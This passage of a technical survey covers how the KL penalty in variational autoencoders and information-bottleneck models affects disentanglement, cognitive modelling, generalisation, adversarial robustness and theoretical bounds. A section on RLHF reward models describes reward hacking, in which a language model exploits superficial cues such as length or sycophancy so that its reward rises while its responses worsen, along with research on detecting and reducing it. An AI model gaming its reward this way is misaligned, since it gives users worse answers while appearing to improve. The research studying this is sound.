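Variational autoencoders sometimes separate factors, and Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, trace this to the usual encoder's independent noise in each coordinate, a choice made for convenience. With a standard Gaussian prior, rotating every code and reversing the rotation in the decoder leaves the ELBO unchanged, as long as the encoder's noise can rotate too. But independent noise stays aligned with the axes, and only its size along each one can vary.

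The consequences follow from how the noise affects the reconstruction:

1. Near a given code, the decoder acts almost like a matrix. A small change in coordinate j moves the image along column j, in proportion to the column's length ℓ_j.
2. Noise with variance σ_j² in each coordinate adds Σ σ_j²ℓ_j² to the squared error.
3. In dimensions with little noise, the part of the KL penalty that depends on the noise is about −½ Σ ln σ_j², so it depends only on the product of the variances.
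4. For a fixed product, the added error is smallest when σ_j²ℓ_j² is the same in every dimension. The error that remains grows with the product of the column lengths.
5. Rotating the code changes the column lengths, and their product is smallest when the columns are perpendicular.

Suppose the decoder stretches one direction of the code by 4 and a perpendicular one by 1. With the axes along these directions, the product of the column lengths is 4. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives both columns a length of 2.92, and the product rises to 8.5. For the same added error, the rotated code needs ln(8.5/4), or 0.75 nats, more rate. If the decoder stretched both directions equally, every rotation would need the same rate, and training would not favor any of them.

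This alignment is similar to principal component analysis, which also picks perpendicular directions. Rolínek and colleagues note that it supports a conjecture by Burgess and colleagues, who suspected that the independent noise caused the alignment and that the dimensions differ in how much they help reconstruction. The alignment does not require a β above 1. It can recover meaningful factors when they change the image in perpendicular ways and by different amounts. Whether they do depends on the data and the loss.

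Work from 2025 and 2026 gives little support to the claim that more compression means more disentanglement. In the experiment with two lines, the code separated the factors when the data were balanced, but at 10 nats the unbalanced data produced four active dimensions instead of two. In *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense* (2025), D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues found less separation at 50 nats than at 5,000. Strano and colleagues cite theoretical work from 2019 in which β mainly controls how much the codes of different inputs overlap. Their own results suggest that the pressure that aligns the axes should weaken if perceptual losses make the dimensions equally valuable, but they did not test this prediction by measuring disentanglement.

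### Models of limited perception and memory

Psychologists use β-VAEs as models of a mind with limited capacity. *Optimal forgetting* (Nagy, Török and Orbán, 2020) linked variational autoencoders to rate-distortion theory in a model of episodic memory, the memory of particular events. In such models, the order in which the penalty removes information is a prediction about human errors.

D'Amato and colleagues applied the idea to number sense, the ability to judge roughly how many objects are in view. They trained models on 50,000 images of 1 to 50 black squares. They used 14 target rates from 50 to 5,000 nats and penalized rates above or below the target. They then used linear models to estimate the number of squares from the codes. As controls, they trained models whose loss also included the error in estimating the number.

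| Target rate and training loss | Average error in number | Weber fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 nats, reconstruction only | 5.08 | 0.39 |
| 50 nats, reconstruction and number | 3.70 | 0.25 |
| 5,000 nats, reconstruction only | 1.71 | 0.11 |
| 5,000 nats, reconstruction and number | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The Weber fraction measures the noise in a number estimate on a logarithmic scale. An unbiased observer with a Weber fraction of 0.11 correctly judges 30 squares to be more than 25 about 95% of the time, and one with a Weber fraction of 0.39 does so about 68% of the time. Between the extremes, both kinds of error fell with the target rate along a power law.

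The number of squares takes at most ln 50, or 3.9 nats, to encode, so limited capacity alone does not explain the poor result at 50 nats. Pixel reconstruction rewards information about the squares' positions and sizes, and rewards information about their number only indirectly. Adding the number to the loss reduced the error at the same target rate. A linear readout can also miss information that the code represents nonlinearly.

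Models with rates between 300 and 1,000 nats best matched the judgements of adults who compared the numbers of dots in two images. At lower rates, the models relied more on dot size than people did, and at higher rates, dot size and spacing affected the models' judgements less than people's. These figures depend on the images, the loss and the network, so they are not an estimate of the capacity of human vision.

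The higher targets exceed the amount of information in the images. D'Amato and colleagues estimate that exactly describing an image that contains 50 squares takes about 511 nats, so a model that reaches a rate of 5,000 nats on such images must have a marginal KL of roughly 4,500. They regard the high target as a safety margin for networks that encode inefficiently, but the name "capacity" is misleading above about 500 nats.

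The results for memory are more mixed. *A compressed code for memory discrimination* (Zhou, Noh et al., 2025) analysed experiments in which people saw pictures of everyday objects and later had to distinguish them from similar pictures. It used several neural networks to measure how lossy it would be to compress one picture in each pair into the other. Pairs with lossier compression were easier to tell apart, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.40 for networks that process images and 0.09 to 0.19 for features based on verbal descriptions. For β-VAEs, the correlation was below 0.07 and not significant.

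The measure is a likelier cause than the pixel loss, because an ordinary autoencoder trained to reconstruct pixels did show the effect. For the β-VAEs, Zhou and colleagues used the average reconstruction error of the two pictures, which is a poor guide to how easily one could pass for the other. A second β-VAE measure, how steeply the rate fell as distortion rose across 22 values of β, did better. In a group tested both immediately and a week later, people more often mistook a similar picture for the original when the fall was steeper. This result was less consistent across the other groups.

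Caglar (2026), in *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, inferred rate-distortion trade-offs from the errors that people and deep networks made in visual tasks. People's trade-offs were smooth and flexible, while the networks' were steeper and more brittle, even at the same accuracy. A β-VAE that matches people's overall accuracy may therefore still lose different information than people do.

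## Experiments on test error, unseen data and adversarial inputs

A model has to tell its training examples apart to memorise them. A heavy KL penalty makes this harder by making the codes of different inputs overlap. This suggests the hypothesis that a model whose code holds less information about the input should generalise better to inputs it did not see in training.

A classifier's generalisation is usually measured by its test error, the share of new inputs it labels wrongly, and an autoencoder's by its distortion on new inputs. A model overfits if it does much better on its training data than on new data.

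### The variational information bottleneck

The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 1999, looks for a code that maximises

I(Z;Y) − βI(X;Z),

where Y is the label. At first, researchers could compute both terms only in special cases, such as discrete or jointly Gaussian variables. In 2016, Alemi and colleagues made the method practical for deep networks by replacing I(X;Z) with the rate R and bounding the other term from below with a decoder p(y|z), which predicts the label from the code:

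I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) − D_Y,

where D_Y is the average of −ln p(y|z), the ordinary loss of a classifier. H(Y) depends only on the data, so training minimises

D_Y + βR.

Replacing the label with the input gives the β-VAE objective. Chalk and colleagues independently derived the same bound in 2016 and used it for sparse coding. Achille and Soatto published a related bound that year.

Useful values of β are much smaller here than for autoencoders. At β = 1, no code can achieve a lower loss than an empty one, because D_Y + R is at least H(Y), which an empty code already reaches. For ten equally common classes, H(Y) is only 2.3 nats, so a code of many nats can lower the loss only if β is small.

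### Test error with and without the penalty

On MNIST, Alemi and colleagues used an encoder with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, a 256-dimensional Gaussian code and a single-layer linear decoder. At β = 0.001, the error on the 10,000 test images was 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for a network without noise or penalty. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, gave 1.34%.

A difference of this size is hard to interpret because small differences in training settings changed the error almost as much as the KL penalty did. An earlier study had reported an error of 1.17% for the confidence penalty, which rewards a classifier for less certain predictions, but Alemi and colleagues got 1.36% when they ran the same method.

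The effect of varying β is better evidence for the hypothesis. When β was very small, the encoder's noise shrank towards zero and the test error exceeded the training error. The best results came at rates of roughly 10 to 100 bits. Letting more information through made the code more informative about the labels of training images, but not always about those of test images. The steep rise in error mentioned earlier, where the code could no longer distinguish ten classes, began at a β of about 0.01. Cutting the code from 256 dimensions to two did not reduce overfitting, but widened the gap between training and test results.

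The experiments on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, used features from a network that other researchers had already trained and put new layers on top.

| Classifier | Rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | – | 80.4% |
| New layers, no noise | – | 78.75% |
| New layers, noisy code, β = 0 | over 10,000 bits | 78.87% |
| New layers, noisy code, β = 0.01 | about 45 bits | 80.12% |

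The penalty raised accuracy by 1.25 percentage points, recovering most of what the new layers had lost. Alemi and colleagues suspected that short training or poor settings had caused the initial drop.

The fall from over 10,000 bits to 45 is not strong evidence against memorisation. As noted in an earlier section, 20.3 bits are enough to identify any ImageNet training image, so a 45-bit code could also do so. For the same reason, the index information is at most 20.3 bits in both models, and it may hardly have changed. The features also came from a network trained on the same images, so the bottleneck could not undo any memorisation that had already shaped them.

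In *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning*, Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2024) also trained new layers on the features of pretrained networks, one for ImageNet and one for IMDB film reviews, and found lower accuracy.

| Data | Original network | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.2% | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.1% |
| IMDB reviews | 93.0% | 91.0% | 90.8% | 89.4% |

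They did not test the new layers without a penalty, so the layers themselves may account for part of the loss in accuracy. They also classified each input from a single noisy code, whereas Alemi and colleagues averaged over 12 codes in some of their tests. Still, accuracy fell steadily as β rose, with no sign of an optimum in this range.

Weingarten and colleagues' own objective, which adds a reward for uncertain predictions, raised ImageNet accuracy to between 74.8% and 75.5% and the best IMDB result to 93.2%. The improvement more likely comes from discouraging overconfident predictions, as the confidence penalty does, than from a tighter bound on the bottleneck objective, which is their explanation. Their bound is tighter only than a version of the original that leaves out the constant H(Y). Restoring H(Y) makes the original at least as tight and does not affect training.

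### The claim of adversarial robustness

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually very slightly, to make a model misclassify it. A code with little capacity might lose these small changes along with other detail. Alemi and colleagues reported results consistent with this idea on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, reduced the accuracy of ordinary classifiers to 0%, while models with the penalty did much better over a broad range of β.

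In the ImageNet experiment, the attacker tried to alter 30 correctly classified photographs so that models would label them "soccer ball". The attack always succeeded against ordinary networks but only 17 times out of 30 against the bottleneck model. It also needed larger changes to fool the bottleneck model, with an average size of 43.3 compared with 6.5 for the same design without noise. In the other 13 cases, the bottleneck model still misclassified the altered photograph, but not as a soccer ball. On MNIST, models were also surprisingly robust with β close to zero, so the KL penalty cannot fully explain the robustness.

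Korshunova, Stutz, Alemi and colleagues (2021) repeated the tests with stronger attacks in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*. They began with the fast gradient sign attack, which moves every pixel by a fixed amount ε in whichever direction increases the classifier's loss. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so at ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey. No classifier should then exceed 10% accuracy, the rate for guessing among ten classes. The bottleneck models scored higher, so the attack was failing to find damaging changes that had to exist.

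Projected gradient descent is a stronger attack that takes many small steps and can restart from different random points. With ε = 0.2 and 40 steps per attempt, adding restarts eventually reduced the accuracy of the MNIST models to zero. Korshunova and colleagues concluded that the earlier results probably reflected gradient obfuscation, in which the loss around an image is so flat or uneven that its gradient gives an attacker little help in finding nearby adversarial examples.

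The conditional entropy bottleneck, a related method whose prior depends on the class, was tested on CIFAR-10. A standard version of projected gradient descent was again an unreliable test of robustness, since some ordinary classifiers scored higher under it than the 45.8% accuracy reported for a network trained specifically to resist attacks. A combination of stronger attacks reduced the ordinary classifiers' accuracy to 0%. The bottleneck models varied widely between random seeds, and the best kept 15.8%. The bottleneck may therefore provide some real protection, but it was small and unpredictable, and the cause of the variation was not found.

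Another experiment used a constructed problem in which a good bottleneck should help. Each input has two numbers. The first has a sign that always matches the label and a size between 0 and 10. The second has a sign that matches the label 90% of the time and a size of at most 1. A classifier that used only the first number would always be right, and an attacker who could shift each number by 1 would fool it in only 10% of cases. The ideal code carries 1 bit, the sign of the first number. Although that bit was enough, compression did not select the more robust feature. The trained bottleneck classifier also used the second number, so an attacker could mislead it by shifting that number.

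Weingarten and colleagues ran their tests three years later, but the results do not settle the question for images. They used the fast gradient sign attack and the Carlini–Wagner attack, without the restarts that had exposed the problem on MNIST. Against the ordinary ImageNet network, the fast gradient sign attack succeeded 68.9% of the time at ε = 0.1 but 67.7% at ε = 0.5, whereas an effective attack should succeed at least as often when it is allowed larger changes.

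The text results are harder to dismiss as gradient obfuscation because the attacks alter characters or words without following gradients. One attack that replaces words fooled the ordinary classifier on every review tested. With the penalty, it succeeded 41.6% of the time at β = 0.001, 62.9% at 0.01 and 99.1% at 0.1. An attack that alters spelling succeeded 54.3% of the time against the ordinary model, 35.1% at β = 0.001 and 90.0% at β = 0.1. A light penalty was associated with more robustness, but a heavier one removed the benefit. These figures come from only 200 reviews, and random codes may have disrupted an attack that selects changes based on the classifier's output.

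Korshunova and colleagues describe a similar dispute about autoencoders, where an attacker tries to make the decoder produce a visibly different image. Camuto and colleagues found that a larger β made β-VAEs more robust, but Kuzina and colleagues challenged this using other measures. Cemgil and colleagues pointed to a likely weakness in the objective, which does not control the encoder's behaviour away from the training data.

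### The tetromino experiments

Bozkurt, Brooks and colleagues ran the most direct test of the hypothesis for autoencoders in *Rate-Regularization and Generalization in VAEs* (2021). They trained more than 6,000 models, mostly on artificial images so that they could control how far the test images were from the training images.

Each of their 163,840 colour images shows one J-shaped tetromino, a piece made of four squares. Five factors vary: rotation, colour, size, horizontal position and vertical position. A J looks different at every angle, so a model that reproduces a memorised image instead of the right one makes a visible mistake. They divided the images in four ways:

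| Split | Training images | How the test images differ |
|---|---|---|
| Random half | 81,920 | Most have close neighbours in the training set |
| Checkerboard | 82,021 | They combine familiar values in ways absent from training |
| Constant volume | About 8,000 to 65,000 | Fewer training images cover the full range, so neighbours are farther away |
| Constant density | About 8,000 to 65,000 | All images come from a narrower range, so neighbours stay close |

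Bozkurt and colleagues mainly compared networks with one hidden layer to networks with three, using 512 units per layer. All the networks had ten latent dimensions and a standard Gaussian prior. The researchers used 12 values of β from 0.001 to 5 and trained each model five times from different starting points.

With the random half, the experiments showed no sign of memorisation, and the deeper networks had lower rates and lower distortions on test images. The interesting differences appeared when only 16,384 images covered the full range of factors.

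In the networks with one hidden layer, reducing β always lowered the distortion on training images, but on test images the distortion fell at first and then rose somewhat. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, since too little compression should lead to overfitting. Stopping training early removed the rise, which supports the overfitting explanation but also means that a heavier penalty was not the only way to prevent the rise.

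The networks with three hidden layers did the opposite. At large β, some reconstructions of test images looked like other images from the training set. At small β, this memorisation disappeared and the test distortion was lower. The difference between training and test distortion also grew with β, although a regulariser should reduce it.

The checkerboard gave similar results, although it had five times as many training images. When Bozkurt and colleagues reduced the number of images at constant density, the curves for the deeper networks hardly changed. The distance from a test image to its nearest training images therefore mattered more than the size of the training set.

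Convolutional networks followed much the same pattern. With three layers, test reconstruction improved steadily as β decreased, but with one layer the trend reversed slightly. On MNIST, FashionMNIST and smallNORB, the shallow networks usually did best at an intermediate β, while the deeper ones came closer to steady improvement. The exception was 3dShapes, a set of rendered objects in coloured rooms, where the deeper network had the clearer optimum. A weaker penalty helped in most settings, but the exceptions were not limited to small networks on sparse data.

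The benefit was less general when measured by the probability the models assigned to test images. A β near 1 usually did best when the test images had close neighbours, and also for shallow networks on sparse data. Only the deeper networks on sparse data or the checkerboard clearly gained from a smaller β. On the sparse data, they did best at β = 0.1, where they nearly matched the shallow networks.

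### Where the memorisation takes place

The hypothesis concerns information in the code, but a decoder can store training images in its weights. Bozkurt and colleagues cite a result by Shu and colleagues about a decoder of unlimited capacity. For a fixed encoder, the best such decoder outputs a weighted average of the training images, with the weight of image n at code z equal to

w_n(z) = q(z|x_n) / Σ q(z|x_m),

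where the sum runs over all training images.

Suppose two training images have one-dimensional codes with means −1 and 1, and a new image gets the code 0.2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the decoder gives nearly all the weight to the second training image and reproduces it. If the standard deviation is 1, the decoder blends 40% of the first image with 60% of the second. The decoder can't reproduce the new image in either case, unless that image happens to be such a blend. Adding noise to the code changes the mixture but doesn't stop the decoder from memorising the training images.

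Real networks can come close to this limit. In another experiment, Bozkurt and colleagues trained models on every MNIST digit except 9, then tested how well they reconstructed 9s. A network with three hidden layers usually produced something close to a training image of another digit, while a network with one hidden layer produced passable 9s. Both had the same kind of KL penalty, so the simpler architecture prevented memorisation here.

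### Mutual information or marginal KL

Bozkurt and colleagues estimated the two parts of the rate, mutual information and marginal KL, on the sparse tetromino data to find out which one affected generalisation. When β was above 1, the mutual information fell. Below 1, it stayed at its ceiling of ln N, which is 9.7 nats for 16,384 images, and the marginal KL grew instead. The deeper networks generalised best at β = 0.1, where the measured information had already stopped growing. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore attribute the further improvement to the marginal KL. In their view, forcing the pooled codes into a Gaussian shape can harm generalisation. For example, data with distinct classes have to share one continuous region of codes, so the decoder must change abruptly at the boundaries between classes.

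They then trained models that penalised only one of the two parts of the rate. Penalising the marginal KL alone produced almost the same curve of test distortion against rate as penalising the whole rate, while penalising the mutual information alone produced a very different curve.

The comparison is less conclusive than it looks, because the measured quantity is the index information. Once this reaches ln N, its maximum, it is constant and has no effect on training, so at small β penalising the whole rate is nearly the same as penalising the marginal KL alone. The marginal KL measured on a training set also includes any population information beyond ln N, so the codes may have gained detail about new images without raising the index information estimate.

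The experiments show that pressure on the rate above 9.7 nats made unseen images harder to reconstruct. The harm could come from the Gaussian shape, the loss of fine detail or both. Repeating the runs with a flexible prior fitted to the codes would help separate these causes, and Bozkurt and colleagues recommend studying other priors.

### Why compression costs an autoencoder more

A classifier can discard most of its input without losing accuracy. If the image determines the digit, a code that contains only the digit holds 2.3 nats and allows perfect classification. The classifier does not need the other details in the image and might overfit to them.

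An autoencoder has no such surplus, because its target is the input itself. Bozkurt and colleagues make this point with the lower bound from the rate-distortion plane:

D ≥ H − I(X;Z).

Each nat of information removed from the code raises the lowest possible distortion by one nat. The bound also applies to new inputs if H and I(X;Z) refer to the population. Compression can still lower an autoencoder's test distortion, but only if the reduction in overfitting outweighs the loss of detail. That may have happened in the shallow networks on sparse data.

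The two sets of experiments are therefore compatible. For classifiers, moderate compression sometimes improves accuracy slightly, but too much makes the classes indistinguishable. For autoencoders, the loss of detail usually outweighs any protection against overfitting.

### Reward models with a KL penalty

Recent tests have moved to reward models, which companies use to train chatbots. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score the preferred one higher. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then trains a language model to write responses that score highly. If the reward model has learned a superficial cue, such as length, the language model can exploit it, and its scores keep rising while its responses get worse. Researchers call this reward hacking.

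A reward model resembles a classifier, because each comparison contains at most 1 bit about which response people preferred. Its test is harder than ordinary classification, though, because training the language model shifts responses away from those in the reward model's training data and towards those the reward model scores too highly.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, applied the variational information bottleneck to this problem. An encoder turns each response into a noisy Gaussian code, and a small network computes the score r from the code. If z_w and z_l are the codes of the preferred and rejected responses, training minimises the average of

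−ln σ(r(z_w) − r(z_l)) + β (KL_w + KL_l),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns the difference in scores into a probability, and each KL term compares one response's code distribution with a standard Gaussian. The stated aim is to remove information that is irrelevant to preferences. But the penalty bounds all the information about the response, so it also applies to the part that predicts preferences.

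The InfoRM paper first reports a simulation in which a model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human judge. Its preferences served as training labels for smaller reward models, with 25% of the labels deliberately reversed in one version. With an ordinary reward model, the reward model's score rose late in training while the simulated judge's score fell. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising. InfoRM also performed better on prompts from a different dataset.

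In tests with real human preferences, Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare chatbots trained with different reward models. On prompts that asked for help, the InfoRM chatbot won 54.5% of comparisons with the one trained on an ordinary reward model, lost 12.0% and tied the rest. Its responses were also shorter. In their tuning runs, a β of 0.1 and 128 latent dimensions worked best.

A larger study, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), covered four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It tested generalisation directly by measuring the share of comparisons in which the reward model scored the right response higher. The figures below are averages over two test sets from the same source as the training data and four from other sources.

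| Language model | Same source, ordinary | Same source, InfoRM | Other sources, ordinary | Other sources, InfoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 72.9% | 73.2% | 56.3% | 59.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 71.8% | 73.2% | 58.4% | 60.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.7% | 73.5% | 60.0% | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.2% | 73.8% | 64.1% | 65.4% |

On data from the same source, InfoRM did better than the ordinary model in four of the eight individual comparisons and worse in the other four. On data from other sources, it did better in all 16. This is some of the best evidence that a KL penalty can help a predictive model with unfamiliar inputs. However, the gains are modest, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty because InfoRM also has a narrow layer, added noise and an extra network for the score, which the ordinary model lacks.

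The results after reinforcement learning were mixed. A common defence against reward hacking is a different KL penalty, which keeps the language model's word probabilities close to those it had before reinforcement learning rather than limiting the information in a code. The next table compares InfoRM with an ordinary reward model used with this penalty. Each cell gives InfoRM's wins and losses, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

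| Language model | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts | Harmlessness prompts, with extra distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.4% / 9.9% | 34.9% / 28.4% | 42.8% / 16.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1% / 12.1% | 25.1% / 27.3% | 42.1% / 18.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5% / 9.1% | 37.6% / 32.9% | 45.2% / 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1% / 14.7% | 29.7% / 37.8% | 33.9% / 27.1% |

InfoRM won clearly on helpfulness prompts, but on harmlessness prompts it lost more often than it won for two of the four models. Miao and colleagues found that some reward hacking remained on the harmlessness prompts late in training. When they used twice as many helpful prompts as harmless ones, which lowers the risk of hacking, InfoRM won 44.4% of the harmlessness comparisons and lost 11.4%.

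The last column adds a penalty on responses whose codes lie far from the codes of the language model's responses before reinforcement learning. This penalty was introduced after responses that GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking appeared as outliers among InfoRM's codes. Outliers were a less reliable sign of reward hacking in an ordinary reward model. With the extra penalty, InfoRM won more often than it lost in every row. Compression therefore produced codes that helped detect reward hacking, but it did not prevent reward hacking on its own.

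### General compression and named biases

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) criticises InfoRM because its KL penalty does not specify which details the reward model should drop. If longer responses are usually preferred in the training data, length helps to predict the labels, so training can favour keeping it in the bottleneck. The paper's method, DIR, penalises information about an attribute the designer names, such as length, format or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

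DIR estimates that information with a second network, q(b|h), which predicts the attribute b from the reward model's internal state h. The estimate is the average of ln q(b|h) over real pairs of states and attributes, minus its average over randomly matched pairs. This is an upper bound on the information if the predictor is accurate, but it is zero if the predictor ignores h, no matter how much h reveals about b. The KL penalty avoids this problem because the rate is an upper bound for any fixed prior. Li and colleagues report that DIR reduced all three biases and improved the resulting language models on several benchmarks.

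Removing one bias can create another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on a reward that subtracted points for length, using two penalty strengths and four random seeds for each. Responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

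Lamparth and colleagues prove that a score computed on a fixed set of responses cannot show whether a bias was removed or moved to another feature. The evaluation has to include responses from the newly trained language model and track several features at once. They surveyed 30 published attempts to reduce such biases, none of which reported enough evidence to certify success.

This affects how strongly the InfoRM results support the original hypothesis. The accuracy figures for reward models come from fixed sets of responses. The response lengths and GPT-4 comparisons come from newly trained language models, so they are more informative. But shorter responses alone are not enough to conclude that the bottleneck removed irrelevant information, because the language model might have learned to exploit another cue. Testing this would require measuring confidence, sycophancy and factual accuracy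 in the same runs, at several values of β, with the rest of the reward model unchanged.

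## Theorems linking information in the code to generalisation

Experiments test only particular models and datasets, so several researchers have looked for a proof that less informative codes generalise better. They bound the generalisation gap, which is a model's average loss on new data minus its average loss on the training data. Many of their bounds contain a mutual information, but the term refers to two different quantities, and the KL penalty limits only one of them.

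### Code information and weight information

The rate is an upper bound on code information, I(X;Z). Weight information, I(W;S), measures how much information the trained weights W contain about the training set S.

Xu and Raginsky proved a classical bound based on weight information in 2017. For n training examples and a loss between 0 and M, Vera, Rey Vega and Piantanida (2020), in *The Role of Mutual Information in Variational Classifiers*, give it as

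|average gap| ≤ M √(I(W;S) / (2n)).

If the weights do not depend on the training set, the average generalisation gap is zero, because the model cannot treat the training examples differently from new ones.

The code can contain little information about the input even when the weights contain a lot about the training data. Suppose someone labels 60,000 images by flipping a fair coin for each, and an encoder memorises the labels. Its code is 1 for training images labelled 1 and 0 for every other image. With a prior that gives 0 and 1 equal probability, the penalty is 0.693 nats, or 1 bit, for every image, so the code holds at most 1 bit about its input. But the weights have to store the results of 60,000 coin flips, which amount to 41,589 nats. If the decoder outputs the code as the label, it makes no mistakes on the training images and is wrong on half of all new ones. Xu and Raginsky's bound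 on the generalisation gap is at least 0.59, which is consistent with the actual gap of 0.5.

The reverse is also possible. If someone fixes an encoder that copies its input and a decoder with random weights before seeing any data, the code information is as large as it can be. The weight information and the average generalisation gap are both zero, although the predictions are useless.

A conjecture from 2019 overlooked this distinction. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues proposed that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

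√((2^I(X;Z) + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)),

with the information in bits. For the coin-flip labels, this formula puts the gap below one percentage point at 95% confidence, when it is really 50 points. The argument for the conjecture treated the encoder as fixed before the training data arrived. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues showed with a counterexample in 2020 that it fails when the encoder learns from those data.

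### Bounds for classifiers

Vera, Piantanida and Rey Vega (2018), in *The Role of the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, proved a generalisation bound that includes the code information I(X;Z), for finite sets of inputs and codes. Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024), in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, restate it as a sum of two terms. The first is proportional to √I(X;Z) and shrinks as the number of training samples n grows. The second is of order |Z|/√n, where |Z| is the number of possible codes, and does not depend on how much information the codes carry.

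The 2020 paper extends the result to continuous inputs and codes. It assumes that the inputs occupy a finite volume, that the encoder's output distribution changes continuously with the input, that the codes have a bounded mean square, and that the decoder never gives a class zero probability. The family of networks must also be simple enough for a finite set of representatives to approximate the loss of every member. The proof divides the inputs into cells and replaces each input by the centre of its cell. With high probability, the gap in the classifier's loss is then bounded by a sum whose main term is

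r A √I(X;Z) · ln n / √n.

Here r is 1 divided by the probability of the least likely cell, and A depends on the number of classes, the confidence level and the number of representatives.

This bound takes the worst case over all the representatives, not just the trained network. It avoids the coin-flip counterexample because a family that can memorise arbitrary labels needs a huge number of representatives, which makes the constants large. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR images with three kinds of noisy encoder, Vera and colleagues found that mutual information tracked the gap.

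A bound by Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, contains both kinds of information. They first take an encoder that does not depend on the training set, such as one trained earlier on other data. The gap is then roughly of order

√((I(X;Z|Y) + 1) / n),

where I(X;Z|Y) is the information that the code carries about the input beyond the label Y. This completes the argument for the 2019 conjecture in the case it really covered, and improves on it in two ways. The information is no longer in an exponent, and information about the label no longer counts against the code.

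For an encoder that learns from the training set, they add the information that its weights W_e hold about that set. In nats, the bound becomes

a √((I(X;Z|Y) + I(W_e;S) + b) / n) + c/√n.

The theorem assumes that the sets of possible inputs and encoders are finite, which Kawaguchi and colleagues consider natural for digital computers. They state that a and b grow at most logarithmically with n, and that c grows roughly with the square root of the weight information.

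In the coin-flip example, I(W_e;S) is at least 41,589 nats, so the new term prevents a false guarantee. One can apply the bound at any layer and keep the smallest result. Later layers usually hold less information about the input, but computing them involves more trained weights. At the output layer, only the weight information remains in the bound, as in Xu and Raginsky's. Kawaguchi and colleagues conclude that limiting the information in a code is one way to control the gap but is not necessary.

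### Objections to these bounds

Sefidgaran and colleagues argue that code information is a poor guide to generalisation. Their first objection is that constants dominate the 2018 bound. If a code has ten coordinates, each rounded to one of eight values, the number of possible codes, |Z|, is about a billion. With n = 60,000 training examples, |Z|/√n is about 4.4 million, so reducing the code information would make no visible difference to the bound.

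The 2020 version no longer depends on |Z|, but its constants are also too large. With ten equally common classes, a 256-dimensional code whose coordinates have a mean square of 1, and 95% confidence, one constant adds about 20 nats to the bound even for a single fixed network. Random guessing gives a loss of only 2.3 nats. Vera and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may not be the tightest, and use them to explain how the gap changes rather than to certify a model.

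Another objection is that relabelling the codes does not change the mutual information. A one-dimensional code might put cats below zero and dogs above it. Cutting the line into a thousand intervals and shuffling them leaves the information unchanged, but a decoder then needs a complicated rule to separate the classes. If the shuffle preserves the prior, the rate does not change either. A Gaussian encoder could not produce the shuffled code, so in practice the choice of encoder rules out some complicated codes that the information measure allows.

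Without noise, the information a code carries about a continuous input is often infinite, which makes a bound based on it useless for ordinary networks. Kawaguchi and colleagues reply that it can be finite even in a deterministic network, for example when the inputs all fall in regions where a layer's output is constant. They also give a modified bound for cases where it is infinite.

Sefidgaran and colleagues raise three specific concerns about the 2023 bound:

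1. They see no reason why I(W_e;S) should stay bounded as n grows, since a larger training set gives the weights more to learn. The bound can still shrink if the weight information grows more slowly than n, but that has to be shown for the training method in use.
2. The constant b contains H(Z|X,Y), the uncertainty that the encoder's noise adds to the code, and H(W_e|S), the randomness of the weights given the data. Adding these to the two information terms gives H(Z|Y) + H(W_e), so the bound really contains entropies.
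3. The factor a is built from a number of terms that grows roughly as 2^H(Z|Y), with the entropy in bits. It seems to stay bounded only if those terms decrease quickly enough, and otherwise the exponential dependence returns.

The second concern matters most for the KL penalty, which limits information by adding noise. Suppose a 256-dimensional code is pure standard Gaussian noise, rounded to a grid of width 0.001. It carries no information about the input, but its entropy is about 2,130 nats, all of which enters the bound. More noise lowers the information in the code without lowering this sum. Kawaguchi and colleagues acknowledge that the bound depends on H(Z|X,Y), but respond that this term is zero for a deterministic encoder and stays bounded as n grows for a noisy one. The bound therefore still shrinks at the same rate, but the theorem gives little reason to add noise.

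### A joint penalty on training and test codes

Sefidgaran and colleagues propose an alternative that measures all the outputs together instead of one at a time. They illustrate the difference with a classifier that labels numbers between 0 and 1 by whether they exceed a learned threshold. This rule is so simple that it can hardly overfit, yet if the two labels are equally common, its output carries 0.693 nats of information about each input, however large the training set.

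A threshold classifier can label 60,000 training and 60,000 test inputs on a line in only 120,001 ways. With a prior that spreads its probability evenly over these ways, the KL divergence of the predictions is 11.7 nats. For n = 60,000, the bound √(2 · KL/n) on the average gap between training and test error rates is then 2.0 percentage points. A prior that treats every prediction as a separate fair coin flip gives a KL divergence of 83,178 nats and a bound of 1.67, which is useless because the gap cannot exceed 1.

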